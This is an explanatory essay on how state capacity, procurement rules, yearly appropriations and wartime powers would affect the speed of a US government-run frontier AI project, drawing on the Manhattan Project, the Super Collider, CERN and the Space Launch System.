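# State capacity and the speed of government-run frontier AI development

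## What a government-run AI project would be and which rules would bind it

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the United States, using their own staff and investors' money. Since 2024, a congressional advisory commission, a senator and several writers have proposed a much larger role for the federal government, and in some versions the government would build the systems itself. How quickly it could do so depends in large part on state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. A government can have the money, legal power and votes for a project and still lack the engineers, contracts or building permits to start it. The federal government has never run a frontier AI lab, so the evidence about its likely speed comes mostly from other state technology projects, including the atomic bomb, a particle collider that Congress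 cancelled during construction and a Pentagon cloud-computing contract that lawsuits delayed.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the term a moving benchmark in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, and says Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also developing frontier models. A state project would have to keep building new models to stay at the frontier, because a model that led the field in spring may trail it by autumn.

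In a government-run project, the state sets the technical direction, pays the costs and controls the staff and computers, either directly or through a contractor. Much of what people call nationalization does not meet this definition. For example, a government can own shares in a lab or hold a veto over its products and still leave every research decision to the company.

### Four forms of state control

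At the lowest level of government involvement, officials license or test models that private companies build and pay for. The government influences whether and when a model reaches customers but has little say in how the company designs it.

A government that wants AI for its own use can contract with a private lab. The Center for American Progress notes that the Department of Defense has such a contract with OpenAI for AI services on classified systems. The company keeps its staff, computers and research program, and sells the government part of the output.

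A contractor-operated laboratory is a much deeper commitment. The government owns the site and sets the mission, while a university or company runs the laboratory and employs the staff. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, works this way, and most of its staff are not civil servants. An agency whose own civil servants do the research is a deeper commitment still. Laboratories and agencies are plainly government-run. A contract could also qualify if officials directed the research and controlled the people and machines doing it, but ordinary contracts leave that direction and control with the company.

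The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization, lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials and services and make companies accept contracts for national defense (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The government might therefore reserve the computing power it needs for its own project and leave private labs unable to train frontier models, without taking ownership of any company. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

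Federal rules apply mostly to what the government itself does, so more of them apply as it takes over more of the work. Agencies can spend money only under an appropriation, an act of Congress that usually covers one year. When Congress misses its deadline, it often passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps funding near last year's level and generally bars new programs. Procurement regulations govern what agencies buy and from whom, and a losing bidder can file a bid protest, a formal challenge that can halt the work. Some agencies can instead use an "other transaction", a type of federal agreement that is exempt from most of those regulations.

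Other rules cover staff, computer systems and buildings. Civil-service law sets pay scales and hiring steps. Staff who handle classified information need a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation. A federal computer system needs a formal security approval, called an authority to operate, before it can be used. The National Environmental Policy Act requires a study of a federal action's environmental effects, called an environmental review, and a data center on federal land can trigger one. Inspectors general, who are independent officials within agencies, audit and investigate the agencies' work in all these areas. The table lists the default rules, most of which Congress can waive by statute.

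| Rule | Licensing and testing | Contract with a private lab | Contractor-operated laboratory | Civil-service agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriations | Fund the regulator only | Fund the contract | Fund nearly all the work | Fund all the work |
| Procurement rules and bid protests | Hardly touch the companies | Apply to the award | Apply to the choice of operator, which then buys under its own approved system | Apply to most purchases, including computers |
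| Civil-service pay and hiring | Apply to the regulator's staff | Apply to the officials who manage the contract | Apply to federal overseers, not to the laboratory's scientists | Apply to nearly everyone |
| Clearances and authority to operate | Apply to classified testing | Apply when models enter classified or federal systems | Apply to classified work and federal systems | Apply to classified work and all the agency's systems |
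| Environmental review | Rarely applies | Applies if federal land or money supports construction | Applies to major construction | Applies to major construction |
| Inspector general | Audits the regulator | Audits the contract | Audits the laboratory and its overseers | Audits the whole agency |

Licensing requires legal power over a private business, which a purchase does not, even though licensing looks light in the table. Just Security, an online law journal, argued in response to the president's June 2026 order on AI that the administration could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing unless it invoked an existing statute or Congress passed a new one. Even with a statute, an agency normally has to publish a draft rule and consider public comments before the rule becomes binding.

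### The private pace

Leading companies release new frontier models every few months. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and had two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in use by June 12. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26.

The federal budget process is slower. A president normally sends Congress a budget request in February for a fiscal year that begins in October, eight months later. At Anthropic's pace that spring, a lab would release about four rounds of models between the request and the first day an agency could spend the money. However, two months between announcements at one company is weak evidence of a general rate, and releases come unevenly.

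Private spending on AI is large enough to show up in the national accounts. Wilkins, in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysis that attributed around 38 percent of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related spending. Some economists dispute the calculation, and it covers far more than the labs' own budgets. The nearest comparable federal effort is the Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department, in which agencies use AI to speed up scientific research rather than build frontier models. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects by July 2026, an average of roughly $18 million each.

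A state project's speed would also depend on how quickly it could staff itself. The AI industry employs tens of thousands of people, and the project would have to hire from that pool, take over their employers, or wait while it trained its own staff.

### Where the United States stood in December 2026

By the end of 2026, the federal government strongly influenced when frontier models came out, but companies still built all of them. This arrangement began on June 2, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to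 a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A separate clause specifies that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, the company switched both models off for everyone that night, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The department relaxed the controls on June 30. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the interval as two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July 8 for approval of a broad launch. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 18 days, and OpenAI's wide release slipped by at least 12 days. Neither delay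 is trivial compared with the gap of about two months between models.

Two organizations with quite different politics, the Foundation for American Innovation (in *What Should Be Done*, 2026) and the Center for American Progress, called the voluntary scheme a de facto licensing regime. Their case rests more on the companies' behavior after June 12 than on the text of the order. It is persuasive, because OpenAI had planned an open launch and gave it up when officials asked. Outsiders cannot check much else, because the administration finished its framework in early August but had still not published it by mid-October. At that point, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic matters that were still unknown, including which models the framework covers.

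The episode is limited evidence about state capacity. The Commerce Department took two frontier models out of service within a day, without a new appropriation, contract award or laboratory. Funding new government work was harder, even for a project that would cost far less than a frontier lab. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the June order relied on existing appropriations. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and had not specifically requested money for it in the next year's budget.

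In October Trump added a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It works with six frontier developers under the Accord on Super Intelligence. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the director may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. The task force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

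Three bills in Congress would also extend licensing and testing but leave the building of models to companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

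### Proposals to go further

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known call for a state AI effort in its 2024 report. It urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea and asks how to make one safe. The proposal includes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse the training of new models. Staff would have to make an affirmative case for safety at formal checkpoints before each new stage of the project, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. These controls would add to the ordinary federal rules and are meant to let the project slow down or stop. A state project that adopted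 them might therefore be slower than a private lab by design.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would place 50 percent of the major AI companies in a public fund that Sanders values at $7 trillion. An independent commission would vote the shares to block decisions it judged harmful, and companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, quotes Sanders as saying that the public must be able to "slow it down". Cameron, a critic of the plan, objects that the government cannot keep its votes and also spend the value of its shares, since technology companies pay small dividends and the fund would have to sell stock to raise cash. This objection applies more to the promised payments to families than to the votes. The plan would not create a government-run project, because the state would own half of each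 company but not run its research. Buying the companies outright would cost about $14 trillion at Sanders's valuation, or roughly two years of all federal spending.

Smaller government stakes have also been discussed. OpenAI floated giving the government 5 percent of its shares alongside other companies, although Cameron cites a later report that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had rejected this in private. Trump said "I might" when asked in an October interview about taking a stake.

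The security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over the two labs if investors abandon them. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalization without that condition in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, an October 30 column. He argues that a few untrustworthy owners control a technology that some of their own researchers think could kill everyone, and that the public cannot see inside the labs to judge for itself.

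Many readers took the column for a bailout plan, partly because France had paid heavily for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. Three days later, Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing and named the Defense Production Act as the means of seizure. Ackerman treats the matter as one of sovereignty and says little about speed. Speed would still matter in practice, because the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and a seizure without payment would go straight to court.

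The fullest statement of the opposing view is Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Thierer argues that many firms discover what works by competing, and that officials who own or direct AI companies would have to pick the firms and technical approaches themselves. Companies would then focus on pleasing those officials. Thierer also expects the country to lose ground to foreign rivals, and warns that a government with a stake in AI companies could pressure them to control their models' answers.

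Much of Thierer's evidence comes from industries that the government regulated or held shares in. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board set airline routes and fares and protected existing airlines until Congress abolished it. According to the R Street Institute, the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. These cases are closely relevant to licensing and to Sanders's fund. An official who can keep a failing steel plant open could presumably keep a failing research program open too. But the cases are less relevant to a laboratory with a single technical mission and no customers. The record of government research projects is better evidence for how such a laboratory would perform.

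### Three meanings of "faster"

People who debate the speed of a state project often conflate three quantities. The time to start is the period between the decision to go ahead and the first serious work, which in AI would be a large training run. New appropriations, contract awards, clearances and construction mostly add to this time. The rate of progress is how quickly the models improve once the staff and computers are in place, and it depends more on pay, secrecy and the steadiness of yearly budgets. The chance of finishing is the probability that the project reaches its goal before Congress or a new president cancels or repurposes it.

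A late start can keep a state project behind for years, even if it later advances faster than a private lab. Suppose the two begin with the same knowledge. The private lab advances one unit a year, while the state project waits *D* years and then advances *r* units a year. If *r* is greater than 1, the state project catches up after *rD*/(*r* − 1) years, including the delay. With a one-year delay, catching up takes five years if the state project's rate is 25 percent higher and three years if it is 50 percent higher. At equal rates, it never catches up. Seizing working labs could cut the delay to almost zero, but researchers who dislike the new owner could resign, which might slow the project.

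Finishing is the hardest of these to define for AI, because the frontier keeps moving. The US-China commission named AGI as the end point, though people disagree about how to recognize it. A government that only wanted to stay in the lead would have to win a new appropriation every year for as long as its rivals kept releasing models. Private labs have no guarantee of finishing either, because they depend on investors, and the case Schneier and Sanders make begins when those investors leave.

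## How the Manhattan Project was exempted from peacetime rules

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a state AI effort. The US-China commission invoked it, and the Alexander Hamilton Society notes that the executive order launching the Genesis Mission called the two programs "comparable in urgency and ambition". The original project moved quickly, but under wartime powers that lifted or weakened most of the rules a peacetime program would face.

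President Franklin Roosevelt approved a plan for the bomb in June 1942. According to the Manhattan District's own history (1947), the plan predicted an explosion equal to many thousands of tons of TNT and listed four possible ways to make the explosive material. In August the Army created the Manhattan Engineer District to carry out the plan, and in September it put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon, in charge. The project exploded its first bomb on July 16, 1945, in the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert, 35 months after the District began.

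By the end of the war Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion on factories, towns and university research, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. About 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak. Turnover was so high that more than 500,000 worked on it at some point, the historian Alex Wellerstein estimates in Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*

The same government had started slowly. Roosevelt first heard about a possible uranium bomb in October 1939, in a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard helped draft and Albert Einstein signed. An advisory committee then spent about two years on small research contracts, beginning with $6,000. The work sped up when physicists became convinced that a bomb was feasible and the country went to war. These two changes came within months of each other, so it is hard to say how much of the later speed came from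 the war powers alone.

### Contracts without bidding

Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the U.S. Congress passed the *First War Powers Act, 1941* (1941), which let the president exempt departments from the laws on making and amending contracts whenever this would help the war effort. Nine days later, Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9001* (1941) gave this exemption to the War and Navy Departments and the Maritime Commission. Their officials no longer had to advertise contracts, take competing bids or ask for bonds. They could start work on a letter of intent, pay any share of the price in advance and change the terms later. A list of documents kept by the Manhattan District shows that the under secretary of war passed these powers to Groves.

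For an ordinary purchase, the Army wrote a specification and advertised it so that firms could submit sealed bids. Nobody could write a specification for a plutonium factory in 1942, because nobody had designed one. The exemption saved the weeks that each round of bidding would have taken, and it also let Groves choose a company first and work out the design with it during construction. There were also no losing bidders to challenge the award. Agencies can now get part of this freedom through other transaction agreements.

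Some rules still applied. The act banned contracts that paid a company its costs plus a percentage of those costs, since these let the company earn more by spending more. Roosevelt also kept several labor laws in force and required regular reports on all contracts, though secret contracts went into a separate, unpublished report.

The usual alternative was a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract. The government paid whatever the work cost plus a fee agreed in advance, which the executive order normally capped at 7 percent of the estimated cost. On a job estimated at $100 million, the company could earn at most $7 million, even if the bill doubled. DuPont, the chemical company that designed, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, took a fee of one dollar and asked the government to cover its liabilities. A fixed price would have forced DuPont either to wait for a finished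 design or to charge heavily for the risk. Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts give companies little reason to save money, but in 1942 the Army cared much more about time.

Contractors also brought their own administrative systems. According to the Manhattan District, Tennessee Eastman, which ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, brought a complete pay scale from its other factories, and DuPont did much the same at Hanford. The government therefore did not have to design a personnel system for tens of thousands of workers.

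The University of California operated Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, under a government contract. Groves had first planned a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists the laboratory was trying hard to recruit, objected that military rank would interfere with scientific argument. Under the university's contract, the scientists stayed civilians but did not become civil servants, so the laboratory could recruit through academic contacts and skip federal hiring procedures. Later contractor-operated laboratories followed this model.

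### First claim on materials and workers

Wartime factories filled orders according to priority ratings from the War Production Board, the agency that controlled industrial output. In July 1942 the Manhattan Project received a rating of AA-3, the same as other war construction. Officials deliberately chose an ordinary rating because a high one would have drawn attention. Early in 1943 the project needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but about 80 percent of the company's orders already had the higher AA-1 rating and so took priority.

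Since September 1942, Groves had had the authority to give the top rating, AAA, to any item that would otherwise arrive too late, and the District used it to get the General Electric equipment on time. The Board had wanted a detailed justification for each use, which the project's secrecy made impossible. It agreed instead that the District's liaison officer in Washington could approve a AAA rating on his own and report it within 24 hours. The District says no other agency had such an arrangement.

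The Manhattan District used the AAA rating for only about $77 million of orders up to March 1946, less than 4 percent of what the project had spent by the end of the war. Still, over five months in 1944 and 1945, the District accounted for 41 percent of the value of all AAA orders in the country. A government that needs to move quickly may have to override normal priorities for only a few items, provided its staff know which ones are delaying the work.

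Some of the speed came from persistence and had little to do with legal power. Los Alamos needed 70 machine tools in early 1944, and manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. The liaison office learned that an aircraft plant on Long Island was losing its contracts. It stationed an officer there to stop anyone else from taking the plant's tools, negotiated with the Navy and kept Army trucks ready to leave for New Mexico, and Los Alamos got all 70. When the project could not get enough copper for its electromagnets without hurting shell production, the District borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury, which no private company could have done.

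The government also gave the project special treatment on labor. The federal employment service sent job applicants to the project before offering them any other work. The Manhattan District reported that the War Manpower Commission made other employers release machinists and toolmakers despite the employers' protests, and that people who quit while the project still needed them could in principle be barred from other jobs for 60 days. The National Labor Relations Board put union petitions on hold because its public hearings might have revealed secrets.

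The Manhattan District concluded that the project could not have succeeded without its priority. The District was judging its own work, but the failures in Japan and Germany support its conclusion. According to the Department of Energy, Japan's bomb research could not keep a high priority as materials ran short. Germany had excellent physicists, but the Department notes that its government never formed a coherent strategy.

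### Money that few in Congress knew about

Roosevelt paid for the early work from emergency funds. The War Department then placed the project's money inside broad Army appropriations, under headings such as "expediting production", and most members of Congress voted for it without knowing what it was for. In June 1943 Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked Senator Harry Truman, who was leading an inquiry into wartime waste, not to investigate the project's plants, and Truman agreed. Stimson did not brief House leaders until February 1944, and Senate leaders learned of the project a few months later.

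Groves therefore never had to defend the project at a public hearing or wait for Congress to approve a new program. This allowed the project to build full-scale plants for several methods at once, which it did because the 1942 plan had not established which of its four methods would work. An appropriations committee might well have asked why it should pay for factories that the Army expected to abandon. The arrangement also meant that almost nobody outside the project could question $2.2 billion of spending until it was over.

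Other rules did not need lifting because Congress had not written them yet. The National Environmental Policy Act took effect in 1970, and most large agencies got inspectors general only after a 1978 law. The Army took the land at Hanford from farmers and townspeople in 1943. DuPont was building reactors there within months, and the government is still cleaning up the radioactive waste.

### Secrecy inside the project

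Compartmentalization is the rule that staff learn only what their own task requires. Groves considered it central to the project's security, and thought it also kept scientists from straying into questions that didn't concern them. Most workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford did not know what they were making.

Szilard, who worked in the project's Chicago laboratory, told Congress after the war that the rule had delayed the bomb by a year or more, because people who held different parts of an answer could not put them together. His estimate can't be checked, and he was hostile to Groves, who had tried to have him interned in 1942. But there is independent evidence of the problem. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were storing uranium solutions without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction, and Los Alamos had to insist on telling them.

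J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded Groves to accept a different system there, in which guards and censors cut the laboratory off from the outside world but the scientists inside could talk fairly freely and attend a weekly colloquium on the main problems. Oppenheimer argued that they would solve problems faster if they understood the whole project. The laboratory's response to its greatest crisis gives this argument some support. In the summer of 1944 it found that its planned plutonium bomb would not work. It reorganized around a much harder design within weeks and tested that design the following July. However, no laboratory that restricted internal discussion was doing the same work, so the value of open discussion is a matter of judgment.

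Groves was willing to set aside security procedure when it threatened the schedule. Army security officers opposed clearing Oppenheimer because of his past connections with Communists. On July 20, 1943, when Oppenheimer had already been running the laboratory for months, Groves ordered them to clear him without delay because Oppenheimer was essential. Clearances today often take months, so it would be valuable to have one official who could settle a case in a day.

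Trust of this kind could also go badly wrong. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and Communist, joined the project with a group of British scientists, and Groves relied on British assurances about them. Fuchs reached Los Alamos in August 1944, worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb and gave its design to the Soviet Union. He confessed in 1950, the year after the first Soviet atomic test. The open system at Los Alamos helped him see the whole design, but stricter compartmentalization probably would not have stopped him, because his own job gave him access to some of the most important secrets.

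### How well the comparison fits AI

Money can speed up a crash program only if people can divide the problem into parts and work on them at the same time. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, call the extent to which a problem allows this its "surface area". They argue that the United States could have spent 40 percent of its national income on nuclear physics in 1932 and still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what the parts were. Scientists did know by 1942. AI companies now have methods that reliably produce better models, which suggests a fairly large surface area. It is less clear whether those methods are a roadmap to AGI.

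The two authors also put peak spending on the Manhattan Project at about 0.4 percent of national income, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year when they wrote. They assumed that private companies could not afford an AI project on that scale. That assumption has not held up, because private AI spending is now large enough to affect national growth figures. A state project would have to spend a far larger share of the economy than the Manhattan Project did to gain the same advantage over everyone else.

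In 1942 no company was building an atomic bomb, so delays to the government's project mattered only because Germany might build one first. A government AI laboratory, by contrast, would start behind several companies that already have working models.

Hiring was also easier in 1942 than it would be now. Few physicists had better-paid alternatives, and many believed they were in what Jones (1985), in *Manhattan*, the Army's official history, calls a desperate race with Germany. Yet the Manhattan District reports that scientists at its research contractors outside Los Alamos often demanded salaries that officials thought unjustified. The officials paid them because the project could not succeed without those scientists. Pay would be a much bigger problem for a government competing with AI companies than it was when the competitors were universities and industrial laboratories, and a peacetime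 government could not make those companies release their staff.

The Manhattan Project also had a fixed goal, a working bomb, and the Trinity test showed that it had succeeded. A frontier AI laboratory would have no equivalent test to show that its work was complete.

Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. A nuclear weapon does harm directly when a leader launches it, whereas AI models could do harm later, when other people misuse them after a company has released them, a step with no nuclear parallel. Gibbons does find the analogy useful as a warning about concentrating power in one person, whether a president or the head of an AI company. She wants the government to have the time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is a different aim from winning a race. Release also matters for speed,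 because the bomb project had no customers to lose through secrecy, but a laboratory that hid its models would give up the revenue and feedback that private labs get from their users.

The historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that AI differs from the Manhattan Project in its political economy. Private fortunes and financial markets drive AI, whereas ending the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. A government that took over the leading labs would have to manage investors' losses while running the research. CAFE, a legal commentary site, points to a political difference, noting that the government owned the bomb and Congress had declared the war it was meant to win.

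One reply is that Congress could grant the wartime powers again, as it did during the Korean War. In January 1951 it amended and extended the contracting powers of 1941, and President Truman then delegated them to the Defense and Commerce Departments in *Executive Order 10210* (Truman Library). Congress never declared war on North Korea, so a formal declaration is not necessary. The process was faster in 1941, when Roosevelt issued his order only 20 days after Pearl Harbor.

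This reply is convincing about contracts and materials, where new powers could considerably shorten the time needed to start. It is weaker on the rest of the comparison, since no statute can remove the private labs' lead or give AI research a fixed end point. Congress would also have to waive the environmental and oversight laws it has passed since 1945. Both times it granted such powers, the country was fighting a war. The 1941 act was due to expire six months after the war ended, whereas a state laboratory would need its exemptions for as long as it was meant to stay at the frontier.

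## The Super Collider, the Space Launch System and yearly budgets

Groves could hide the bomb's cost in Army accounts that few members of Congress examined. A peacetime AI laboratory would have to request its money openly every year, in competition with other programs. Two American projects depended on such yearly votes. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, after tunneling had begun, but it kept funding the Space Launch System, a moon rocket, through more than a decade of delays and rising costs.

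### What stopgaps and shutdowns stop

Congress has to pass 12 appropriations bills by October 1 to fund the government normally, and it rarely does. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* counts 186 continuing resolutions for fiscal years 1977 through 2019, about four a year. Only three of those 43 years had none.

A continuing resolution hurts a growing project much more than a steady one. If a laboratory planned to double its spending this year, funding at last year's level gives it half of what it planned for. The usual ban on new programs can also delay work that is ready to begin. Before fiscal 2018, the Defense Department identified about 75 weapons programs that the ban would delay. Sometimes Congress doesn't pass the regular bills at all. In March 2025 it passed a continuing resolution for the rest of the fiscal year, the only one since 2000 to replace all 12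 bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions*.

If a stopgap also runs out, the government shuts down, and agencies send most affected staff home, except those who protect life and property. The shutdown that began on October 1, 2025 lasted 43 days, then the longest on record. A contractor-operated laboratory could keep working as long as it had money left from earlier appropriations, but the federal officials who approve its new contracts might be on leave.

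For fiscal 2027, Congress passed a stopgap on September 1, a month early, to fund the government past the midterm elections (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). That law expires on December 11. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that a funding lapse then would be the third of 2026, and the White House has suggested another extension, through March 31. If Congress agrees, an agency that requested money for a new AI program in February 2026 might have to wait until April 2027, 14 months later, to start it.

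Projects with powerful supporters can get around this because Congress can attach exceptions, called anomalies, to a stopgap. The White House has asked for extra money for its Golden Dome missile defense program in the next stopgap, and a president who cared enough about an AI laboratory could request money for it in the same way.

### The Super Collider

American physicists proposed the Super Collider in 1983, and President Ronald Reagan approved it in 1987. It would have sent two beams of protons in opposite directions around an 87-kilometer tunnel and smashed them together at 40 trillion electron volts, more than 20 times the energy of the best American machine. The physicist and historian Michael Riordan (2016) says the Reagan administration chose that energy mainly for political reasons, because it wanted to leap ahead of Europe, although supporters presented it as a scientific necessity.

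The first estimates put construction at just over $4 billion, or about $6 billion with a decade of inflation. The American Institute of Physics recalled after the cancellation that a senior Energy Department official had promised in 1989 to build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all (AIP 1993). Late in 1989 it became clear that the design needed roughly $2 billion more to be reasonably sure of producing enough collisions. The official estimate reached $8.25 billion in 1991 and kept rising.

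Some of this growth was predictable. According to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was*, a later department report found that the first estimates left out more than $1 billion in costs, including the land and the detectors that would record the collisions.

The choice of site also raised the cost. Many physicists wanted to build at Fermilab, an accelerator laboratory near Chicago that already had the staff and much of the equipment. But the Energy Department's leaders recognized that they could not simply give one state a project worth more than $5 billion, so they invited bids from every state and chose Waxahachie, Texas. Riordan and two co-authors estimate that starting from nothing there added about $2 billion. The department estimated $495 million to $1.03 billion, but did not count the value of Fermilab's experienced staff.

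The Texas location also made recruitment harder. Many of the senior physicists who had designed the collider went back to tenured jobs elsewhere, so the laboratory hired engineers from the shrinking defense industry, who clashed with the physicists over how to run the project. In particular, the laboratory had no cost-and-schedule control system, which the Pentagon required on large projects to compare the work done and the money spent with the plan.

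In late 1990 Energy Secretary James Watkins had Edward Siskin, one of the engineers, installed in senior management to take control away from the physicists. A control system began working only after the physicist John Rees became project manager in 1992 and cooperated with Siskin. The later department report concluded that the laboratory never fully implemented the system. By 1992 many in Congress believed the project was out of control.

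Yearly budgets made the overruns worse. Riordan writes that the collider had to compete with energy and water projects for money and usually got less than it needed. A shortfall raises the total cost because a laboratory has to pay its managers and maintain its site no matter how slowly construction goes. Suppose a machine needs *W* dollars of construction, the laboratory costs *s* dollars a year to keep open, and Congress provides *A* dollars a year. Construction then takes *W*/(*A* − *s*) years and the total bill is *AW*/(*A* − *s*).

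Suppose a laboratory needs $5 billion of construction and has standing costs of $200 million a year. With a budget of $1.2 billion a year, it is finished in five years for $6 billion. With $700 million a year, it takes ten years and $7 billion. Opponents can then cite the higher cost as a reason for further cuts.

In 1989 the House of Representatives voted 331–92 to build the collider. Over the next four years the Cold War ended and Congress came under pressure to reduce the deficit. *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (Riordan 2000) gives these changes special weight in explaining why the project was cancelled. Foreign partners might have helped pay for it, but in 1993 President Bill Clinton's staff advised against asking Japan for $1 billion, partly because they wanted Japanese aid for Russia more. Prominent physicists in other fields also complained publicly about the project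 as its costs rose. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after the federal government and Texas had spent over $2 billion.

It is hard to say how much of this to blame on the budget process. Riordan thinks the project was too large for one country and that a collider with half the energy would probably have survived. The American Physical Society (APS) reports that speakers blamed bad management and the lack of agreement among physicists.

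Still, the yearly vote gave opponents many chances to use these weaknesses, and they needed to win only once to end the collider. A project with a 90 percent chance of surviving each yearly vote has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten, if the votes are independent.

### Why CERN finished its collider

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had a large overrun too. The estimated cost of its Large Hadron Collider rose over 50 percent, from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. With labor and in-kind contributions, the total approached $10 billion. CERN finished the machine anyway, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

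European governments founded CERN by treaty, and its member states share the cost largely in proportion to national income. A council of their representatives controls the budget and generally decides by consensus. One country's legislators cannot easily stop a project, because their government would have to persuade its partners or leave the organization. When a large overrun came to light in 2001, the council dealt with it internally, whereas the American collider's director had to defend his overruns to Congress under oath.

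CERN had other advantages that a treaty alone would not have supplied. It could reuse a 27-kilometer tunnel, and the project leader, Lyndon Evans, had decades of experience with proton colliders. His team also shared a technical culture that the Texas laboratory lacked, which helped when dozens of magnets failed in September 2008.

The European project was also slow. Serious design work began in the late 1980s, and the council approved construction only in 1996, after countries outside CERN had promised money and equipment. The machine first ran in 2008. CERN's arrangements made the project more likely to be finished but did little to speed it up. An AI laboratory that needed years of negotiation before each large purchase of computers would fall far behind.

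### A rocket that Congress protected

The Space Launch System (SLS) had the political support that the Super Collider lacked. The Obama administration cancelled NASA's previous moon program, Constellation, in 2010. Congress responded with a law requiring NASA to build a heavy rocket and a crew capsule anyway. The law set minimum payloads, called for the use of existing contracts and Space Shuttle technology where practicable, and gave the end of 2016 as the target for operation. NASA's Office of Inspector General later noted that the agency had no clearly defined missions for the rocket and capsule at the time.

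The design kept the Shuttle's main contractors in business, and members of Congress from the contractors' states had good reason to defend it. In many years Congress gave the rocket more money than the president had requested. Even so, it first flew in November 2022, about six years late.

Reusing Shuttle parts saved less time than Congress might have expected. A 2023 audit found that fitting the old components together with new systems was more complicated than NASA had planned, Gizmodo reported. The audit also found that the engine and booster contracts had grown from $7 billion over 14 years to at least $13.1 billion over nearly 25 years, according to Space.com's *NASA's Artemis moon rocket will cost $6 billion more than planned*.

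The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of the Artemis Missions* (2021) estimated that each of the first four launches would cost $4.1 billion. This covers production and operations for the rocket, its Orion capsule and the ground systems, but not money already spent on development. The auditors attributed the expense partly to cost-plus contracts awarded without competition and to the discarding of nearly every part except the capsule after one flight. Inspector General Paul Martin told Congress that the program's costs were unsustainable. A 2023 audit raised the estimate to at least $4.2 billion per launch.

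In 2015 Congress also directed NASA to design a more powerful upper stage for the rocket. NASA added the stage to Boeing's contract in 2017 for $962 million, with delivery due in March 2021. By March 2026 the contract value was almost $2 billion and there was no delivery date. The larger rocket needed a new launch tower. Before the upper stage had final requirements, NASA hired Bechtel to build the tower, and that contract grew from $383 million to almost $1.6 billion.

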